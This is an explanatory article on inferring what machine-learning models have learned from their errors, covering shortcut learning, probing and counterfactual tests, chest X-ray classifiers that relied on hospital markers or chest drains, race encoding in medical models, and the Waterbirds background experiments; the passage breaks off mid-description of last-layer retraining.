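# Diagnosing a model's learned concepts from its mistakes in real use

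## What a mistake can reveal about a model's concepts

Machine-learning models learn categories from examples rather than written definitions. To teach an image classifier to recognize cows, engineers label photographs and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network until its labels mostly match theirs. This agreement doesn't show which property of the photographs the network's labels depend on. Engineers, users and accident investigators therefore often work backwards from mistakes. When a system repeatedly fails in the same way, they infer what it must have learned instead of the intended concept. Whether the inference holds depends on what else could have produced the same mistake.

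*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a three-layer network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. At least three rules would have produced that result: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. More test pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network used. When the researchers tested it on pictures that broke the link between object and corner, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had relied on position.

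The changed test shows only that shape did not drive the answers. The network might still have contained some trace of shape, but accuracy scores cannot show whether it did. Information is *encoded* if someone can read it from the model's activations, the values of its internal units while it processes an input. Encoded information is *used* if altering it changes the output. A *learned concept* is a distinction among inputs that a model has come to draw, whether or not it matches the human category of the same name. This network's concept of a star was roughly "something in the top right or bottom left".

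Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that BERT, an early language model, encoded some information that it used to predict words and some that it didn't. From BERT's activations, they could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they deleted that information from the activations, BERT still predicted words with 94% accuracy, the same as before, so it wasn't using the information at that point in the network. Deleting information about parts of speech cut accuracy to 12%.

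A *spurious feature* is an input property that goes with the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the link between them by dividing input features into those that are relevant to the task and those that aren't. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut appears when the model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The people who set the task determine which features are relevant. If they wanted to sort birds by habitat, for example, the background would be relevant.

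*Overextension* is applying a category label to things outside the category. Geirhos and colleagues mention that standard networks label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, and that a network might label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

A *field error* is a mistake that nobody set out to provoke. It can occur in real use, on data from a new site, or by accident during a test. For example, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten locations. It mislabelled 19% of new animal photographs from those locations and 41% of photographs from nine other locations in the same region.

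Learning the scenery may not fully explain the classifier's errors at new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error rate still more than doubled, from 8% at familiar locations to almost 20% at new ones. Lighting and camera type also change with location, so they may contribute to the errors.

### Five explanations of one repeated error

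The standard example in this literature is a cow on a beach. Beery and colleagues (2018) report the labels that Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, gave three photographs. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. A third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that current systems may still rely on backgrounds when the object is missing or unclear. If a classifier keeps missing cows on beaches, there are at least five possible explanations.

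The model may never have learned the concept of a cow. It might instead have learned something like "large patchy shape above green", which works well enough for cows in pastures. In that case, inspecting its internals would not reveal a distinction between cows and other things.

A model may also encode a concept without using it. In the beach pictures, its activations would distinguish cows from other things, but the label would not depend on that distinction. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, seem to encode where objects are but often fail to use that information when answering. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, directly altered the spatial information in ten such models and found that the changes affected the answer only from the middle layers onward.

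A model may also use the right concept but give another feature more weight. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Asked for the colour, the models sometimes gave the one in the picture and sometimes the usual one, "yellow". The researchers could read the pictured colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. How strongly a model encoded that colour barely predicted whether it would answer correctly (a correlation of 0.20), while the gap between the two candidate answers in the last layer predicted it well (0.85). When the researchers replaced the activations from the odd picture with those from an ordinary one, 60% to 84% of outputs switched from the pictured colour to the usual one. Those switches can only come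 from trials in which the model had first answered with the pictured colour, so they show that the models can use it. The last-layer result is good evidence, but not proof, that the usual colour outweighed the pictured one in the failed trials.

An apparent mistake can also come from a wrong label. Beery and colleagues describe a large wildlife dataset, Snapshot Serengeti, in which one species label sometimes covers up to ten frames although the animal appears in only a few of them. A model that correctly called the other frames empty would be marked wrong. Ambiguous labels cause the same problem less visibly. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses a picture of a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, which people call a teapot and many networks call a golf ball. He points out that two people looking at Michelangelo's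 *David* might answer "man" and "marble" even if their eyesight is similar.

Last, the fault may lie in the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A bug in any of these can look like a gap in the model's knowledge, and so can the step that cuts text into chunks, called tokens, before the network receives it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of models failing to spell "strawberry", a word that may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". If a model has no direct access to the letters, its limit is closer to a perceptual one than a cognitive one. In the cow case, the upload page might crop every photograph to a square and cut off the animal.

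A mistake can have several of these causes at once, and they need different fixes. More photographs of cows on beaches may help a model that lacks the concept, but they won't correct a bad crop.

### How far one error moves the odds

Probability theory gives a compact way to compare two explanations in the light of a piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first explanation divided by the probability of the second, before seeing the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

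In a hypothetical example, a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach. It may have no cow concept, or it may have one that the background outweighs. If the probability of this kind of error is 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.8 under the second, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who began at even odds should then raise the probability of a missing concept only from 50% to 53%. The error is striking, but it is weak evidence for a missing concept because it is likely under both explanations.

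When one network misses ten similar photographs, the errors are weaker evidence than ten independent errors, whose ratios would multiply to about 3.2. Whichever explanation is right, a network that misses the first photograph will probably miss the rest.

The explanations differ on whether the network encodes "cow", so a further test is to try to read the concept from its activations on the pictures it got wrong. If this would succeed with probability 0.9 when the concept is encoded and 0.1 when it is not, a success multiplies the odds that it is encoded by 9, and a failure divides them by 9. The original error slightly lowered those odds, so a success leaves them at 8 to 1. The test cannot distinguish a concept that is encoded but unused from one that is used but outweighed, because both would pass equally easily. Telling them apart requires an intervention.

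Likelihood ratios near 1 also occur in measured data. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) examines messages that one language model sends another, and records separately whether the receiver read the task correctly and whether its final answer was right. On five of the six datasets, a wrong answer was poor evidence that the receiver had misread the task. The failure rates after a misreading and after a correct reading differed by at most five percentage points, with overall failure rates between 24% and 90%, so the likelihood ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2. On the sixth and smallest dataset, the difference was 14 points. A right answer was also poor evidence of a correct reading, since about a third of the misread messages across all the datasets still led to right answers.

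Prior odds need the same care, because vivid examples inflate them. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) analyses the errors of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a benchmark of animal images. The harder half of the benchmark is meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds. Only 6.7% of the errors came from reliance on the background, while about 60% were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. On ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, the background accounted for 9.1% of errors. These shares are approximate, because they rely on heat maps of which image regions mattered and on another model to determine which animals look alike. Still, they suggest a low prior probability that the background caused an error, even when the background is unusual.

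### Competence and performance

A system can make a mistake despite having the relevant concept, a problem psychologists faced long before machine learning researchers did. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers show them objects that seem to float unsupported, they stare for longer, as if surprised. They know about falling, but their poor control of their hands hides it.

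The distinction can also confirm that a failure reflects a lack of ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts could be the reason. So researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He picked up some vocabulary but never mastered the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure was much stronger evidence of an inability to learn language than the other chimpanzees' failure to speak.

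An obstacle to performance moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, because a system with the concept then fails nearly as often as a system without it. A fair test removes the obstacle. Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same or different. Nine image-classifying networks performed at or near chance on this task. On one version, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples. Firestone considers whether the choice of labels, sharpness of vision or a task tailored to humans could excuse the failure, and finds that none does. This is about the strongest purely behavioural evidence one can get for a missing concept, although it concerns one family of networks from the 2010s.

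In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance from competence without referring to what a system "knows". Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always means a missing capacity. In one of their examples, researchers asked language models which of two sentences was better English and had them reply with a number. The same models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, because the models no longer had to judge grammar explicitly.

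Blaming mistakes on obstacles could excuse every mistake, so Millière and Rathkopf require that an obstacle actually lower performance and that it be conceptually separate from the capacity being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. For example, language models complete letter patterns well, but they do worse when experimenters shuffle the alphabet. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general grasp of analogy. Another replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the models to count positions, which they do badly without a tool. Both groups may be describing the results accurately, but they disagree about whether counting is part of the skill being tested.

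Geirhos and colleagues take a contrasting position. They adapt a rule from animal psychology, which is never to credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because this rule guards against reading too much into a success, while Millière and Rathkopf are mostly worried about failures. A careful diagnosis needs both cautions, since successes and failures can both have more than one explanation.

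### Ways of finding out more

Outsiders can analyse a model's errors in real use because they need only a record of its inputs and outputs. However, they do not choose the cases, and the record has a selection effect because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. The methods below add information that the record lacks.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the work since. Researchers run the model on many inputs that people have labelled for some property, store the activations at one layer, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. For a diagnosis, the test set should include inputs that the model got wrong, as it did in the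 banana study. A probe can show whether information is encoded, but on its own it cannot establish that the model uses it. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack. Van Duijn and colleagues note that, for this reason, studies of whether models use what they encode mostly cover small models. They add that the exceptions come from the models' developers, which makes them hard to replicate, and that hardly any internal evidence exists for agents at work.

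A *counterfactual test* changes one thing in the input, the transcript of an agent's earlier steps, or the activations, and checks whether the output changes. Editing an input requires only the ability to query the model. Agarwal and colleagues had an image generator place objects from 33 categories against 20 different backgrounds each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few categories to more than 50 points for others, though flaws in the generated images may explain some of it. For transcripts, the usual method is *resampling*, or re-running the model many times from a chosen point with and without an edit, because a single run may differ by chance. Changing activations requires access to the model's internals and a control for the general damage that an edit can cause. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information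 from a model's activations, accuracy fell from 94% to 12%. As a control, they separately removed the same number of random directions, which lowered accuracy from 94% to 56%. Without that control, the whole drop to 12% would have seemed to show that the model used part-of-speech information.

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a model fail. It observes only the model's behaviour and requires being able to submit many queries, though access to the weights makes the search faster. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial attacks, small alterations computed to flip a model's answer, as tests on the worst possible data for that model. If the answer flips while the meaning of the input stays the same, the model is probably relying on something like a shortcut. A successful search proves that a failure exists but gives little idea of how often it would occur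 in ordinary use. The failures can also be more odd than informative. Firestone describes images of meaningless noise that networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The networks had no way to answer "none of these". When he and a colleague showed such images to people and let them choose only from the networks' labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

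## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on hospital markers

A chest X-ray can reveal where a patient was treated as well as the state of the lungs. Technicians place a small metal token at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, and hospitals use different scanners and process their images differently. These details are not signs of pneumonia, but if pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than another, a classifier can use them to help predict which patients have it.

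In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues examined whether image classifiers rely on hospital markers. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained classifiers on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on X-rays from patients not included in the training data. The study simulated screening with stored images, and nobody used the classifiers in patient care. The mistakes count as field errors because they occurred on data from new sites.

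The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training X-rays | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
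| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were for the single-hospital classifiers when tested on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the significance test could easily have missed a real drop.

The 0.931 is also suspicious because the same classifier scored lower on each hospital's patients alone, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It scored higher on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no information about the lungs, scores 0.861 on the mixture. Part of the difference in rates came from labelling, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as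 pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

To follow that rule, a classifier has to recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 96% of Indiana X-rays. Heat maps showed that the metal tokens influenced it strongly, but covering them would probably not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided the network's representation of each NIH image into 49 regions, and an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

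Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could also use the department to help predict pneumonia.

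These networks show that a model could identify the hospital from the images, but not that the pneumonia classifier used this information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each split evenly between the two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's share of the cases. When the hospitals had equal rates, the classifier scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance also raised the first score (to 0.849) and lowered the second (to 0.683) compared with equal rates.

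This is strong evidence that such networks learn to use the hospital when it predicts the disease. The original data had an imbalance of about 28 to 1, well within the range the experiment covered. Even so, the classifier trained on both hospitals probably also learned something about lungs. It had the largest drop in Indiana but also the highest score there, although the small number of cases makes that ranking uncertain.

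### Editing the suspected marks on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected the disease from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a classifier could tell them apart by any consistent difference between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on a similar dataset, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH collection. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian images and tested on the first dataset also did much worse, even though the Valencian positives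 and negatives came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models did no better, so the network's size did not explain it. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Publications tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

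They then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left–right markers, arrows added for publication, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally check for signs of COVID-19. A saliency map shows which region influenced the output, but not which property of that region mattered.

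DeGrave and colleagues also generated counterfactual images by training a generative adversarial network to make healthy X-rays resemble COVID-19 X-rays and the reverse. In this kind of system, one network alters images while another learns to distinguish the results from real ones. The alterations changed the opacity of the lungs, as the disease does, but often also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so the alterations must have included features that the classifiers used. But because the lungs and markers changed together, the test could not show whether the classifiers relied on signs of disease or on shortcuts such as the markers.

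To test whether individual features affected the classifier's output, the researchers changed them one at a time. When they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the negative image's score as much, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits show that irrelevant features could greatly change the output, but not how many ordinary diagnoses depended on those features.

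*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for the source of such problems in the data, using "shortcut detectives", classifiers built to respond to a single image property such as sharpness or contrast. Each of these two properties separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection can remove some shortcuts before training.

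Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and that patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts. They concluded, plausibly, that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease, but they did not measure that share directly.

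### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Medical practice itself can create shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how people sample data. A metal token predicts pneumonia only because somebody combined X-rays from particular hospitals. But a chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so drains and collapsed lungs appear together at almost any hospital.

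In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues discovered this problem when a radiologist reviewed X-rays that a classifier had got wrong and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the cases had drains. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

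The researchers use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecorded subgroups within a label. Poor results in such a subgroup can have causes other than a shortcut, as two of their other examples show. A hip-fracture detector found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. A classifier of abnormal bone X-rays did badly on degenerative joint disease, where only 60% of the abnormal cases had the right label. Likewise, lung collapses without a drain might be smaller or less accurately labelled. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the dataset's labels came from radiology reports and that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. If the lung had already re-expanded, a classifier that detected only the drain would be scored as correct for finding a collapse that was no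 longer there.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested the drain explanation more directly. Classifiers were known to differ in how well they detect collapsed lungs in men and women, and drains were also unequally common in the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. This supports the drain explanation, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove equal performance. A still more direct test of the classifier's reliance on drains would be to paint the drain out of an X-ray and check whether the score falls.

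Finding subgroups by eye takes a lot of a radiologist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They grouped the collapsed-lung X-rays by the classifier's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. The same method did not produce useful groups for the bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that such grouping can fail because networks learn during training to ignore nuisance differences between images, so the property behind an error may leave little trace in the features.

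### Whether diagnostic models use race

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray classifiers more often labelled sick patients as healthy when the patients belonged to under-served groups. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) suggested how this could happen. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on images from other institutions.

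Radiologists generally consider it impossible for a human reader to identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In a 2025 study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a simple classifier using a chest X-ray model's features recovered demographic information better than three experienced radiologists did. Gichoya and colleagues could not find how their networks identified race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team no longer recognized them as X-rays.

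A network that predicts race may be relying on another characteristic that correlates with it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex well across institutions but race much less accurately. The race predictions seemed to rely on known confounders, which are characteristics distributed differently between racial groups.

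Gichoya and colleagues also wrote that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their experiments did not measure such outcomes. They based this claim partly on a test in which they retrained only the last layer of a disease classifier and could then predict race from its features. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with three controls: a classifier trained only on White patients, a network trained on everyday photographs, and a network with random weights.

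| Source of the features | AUC for White | AUC for Asian | AUC for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had not been trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet race could be predicted from its features as well as from the disease classifier's. Being able to predict race from a classifier's features is therefore about equally likely whether or not the classifier uses race, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. Glocker and colleagues give the example of sorting coloured shapes. The same two measurements might be used to sort objects by colour and, with different weights, by shape, even if shape has no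 influence on the colour decision.

They then looked in other ways for signs that the classifier used race. First, they resampled the test patients so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. In one dataset, the classifier had wrongly declared 23% of sick Black patients free of any finding, compared with 20% of sick patients overall. After resampling, the figure was about 20% for every group, so much of the reported disparity seems to have come from the makeup of the test set. The disparity remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the classifier detected in 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

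Second, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Adding race and sex did not improve its diagnoses, and the main directions in which its features varied with race differed from the one that best separated sick from healthy patients. The ordinary disease classifier showed no obvious alignment between race and disease either, but its effusion scores were slightly shifted for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects. None of these tests removed race information from a working classifier, so they could not establish whether it used race.

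In 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extended the last-layer test from X-rays to eye and skin images, found demographic information in all three, and argued that encoding it leads to unequal performance. The photograph control weakens any such argument that rests on encoding alone. It is more informative to check whether unfairness rises and falls with the strength of the encoding, as *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposed in 2023.

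In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took six existing image models that had not originally been trained on the study's X-rays. They subtracted the part of the models' features that varied linearly with a given patient characteristic, then retrained a simple diagnostic classifier on what was left. If the characteristic had mattered, accuracy should have dropped.

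| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Average drop in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to detect than sex or race, but removing it reduced performance at least ten times as much. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patient population best predicted how much removing that characteristic reduced performance. Performance gaps between racial groups averaged 0.069, far more than the effect of removing race. The model with the smallest gap was also one of the two that depended most on race.

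Two features of the method limit this result. First, the subtraction removed only linear information, and a more flexible network could still read race from the edited features with an AUC of 0.91. This is less worrying because a further experiment with nonlinear removal on five characteristics gave the same ranking. Second, the researchers retrained the diagnostic classifier after each removal, whereas the BERT experiments did not retrain the model. The retrained classifier could have used other clues instead. The result therefore shows that a classifier could diagnose almost as well without linear race information, but not that the original classifier ignored it. It is still better evidence of whether the classifier used race information than any last-layer test, and it counts against the idea that easily readable race information explains the performance gaps.

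### Predicting mistakes from internal features

Internal features can also help identify individual mistakes. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, studied models that outline tumours on scans. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some of the features matched anatomical regions or tumours, and two radiologists agreed with the labels they were shown. When the model's outline was wrong, fewer features were active, and their activations were weaker. In one prostate scan where the model failed, features for the surrounding anatomy were active as usual, but a tumour feature was barely active.

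The team trained a second classifier to predict failures from these features and tested it on 158 prostate scans from a dataset it had not seen. Its AUC was 0.74, while standard measures of the model's confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The classifier is a useful improvement for clinics deciding which outlines a doctor should check first, but it is far from a reliable way to detect failures.

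It is weaker as a diagnosis of why the outlines fail. A faint or unusual tumour could cause both the weak features and the bad outline, without either causing the other. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures which features occur together with failures, not what causes them. They improved some outlines by deleting the patches their detector flagged, but that changes the model's output, not its internal processing. To show that a weak tumour feature caused a failure, they would have to strengthen the feature and see whether the outline improved. The "feeling" in the title is a comparison with human unease, and the experiments can be explained without assuming that the model feels anything.

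### What the drop in accuracy could establish

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is weak evidence of a hospital shortcut, because it can happen without one. Zech and colleagues trained one classifier only on Mount Sinai X-rays, so it could not learn to tell hospitals apart during training, yet its AUC still fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Different patients, scanners or labelling rules could have caused the drop, as could a shortcut within Mount Sinai, such as the department. The drop did show that accuracy at Mount Sinai overstated accuracy elsewhere, which is most of what a hospital would need to know when deciding whether to buy the system.

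An engineer trying to repair a classifier would need to know the cause of its errors. Researchers had to train models on groups with altered pneumonia rates to implicate the hospital, and swap markers between images to show that a COVID-19 classifier responded to them. Reviewing errors on collapsed lungs led researchers to correctly suspect chest drains, but to test this they had to balance how often drains appeared in images with and without a collapsed lung. Researchers have not been able to determine the cause of racial disparities from the errors. Some of the disparity disappeared once the patient groups were comparable, but the disparity in detecting pleural effusion remains unexplained.

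## Bird classifiers misled by backgrounds

Researchers had to work out which shortcut an X-ray classifier had learned, and in some cases they could not tell. They can also deliberately build a misleading correlation into the training data, so that they know what should go wrong and why, and can check a diagnosis against it.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to label each picture "waterbird" or "landbird". They took photographs from a collection of bird species and counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Using the exact outlines included in the collection, they cut out the birds and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of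 the birds of each type were placed on the matching background and 5% on the other. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

The test pictures fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Average accuracy* weights the groups by their share of the training set, so pictures with matching backgrounds make up 95% of it. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group with the lowest score, usually waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on average and close to 0% in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It had labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorized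 many of those exceptions.

A network won't necessarily use a correlation in the data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested for this in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* by comparing accuracy on the same test birds against both backgrounds. They also varied the share of mismatched pictures in the training set of a smaller network, ResNet-18.

| Mismatched training pictures | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
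|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

Because the birds are the same on both backgrounds, the background must cause the gap in errors, which widens as mismatches become rarer in training. This confirms the planted diagnosis, but the background doesn't explain every error. When bird type and background were uncorrelated in training, the network still missed about 16% of waterbirds and only 2% of landbirds, likely in part because the training set has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. With 5% mismatches, it missed 54% of waterbirds on land, and perhaps 16 of those 54 percentage points would have occurred without the correlation.

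The network correctly labeled 46% of waterbirds on land, which it could not have done without some information about the bird. This is evidence against concluding from the failures alone that it had never learned what a waterbird looks like, but it does not show how much information about the bird the network encoded.

### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network like ResNet-50 has two parts. All the layers except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features:

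score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here the z's are the features, the w's are the weights for that class and b is a constant. If the features do not distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, no choice of weights will. If they do, but the weights favour the background, new weights should fix many of the errors.

Kirichenko and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then froze its features and ran held-out pictures through it. They built a balanced set from these pictures by keeping every picture in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the other groups, so that the background carried no information about the type of bird. They replaced the final layer with a new one, fitted to the balanced set by logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeated the fit ten times with different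 random draws and averaged the weights.

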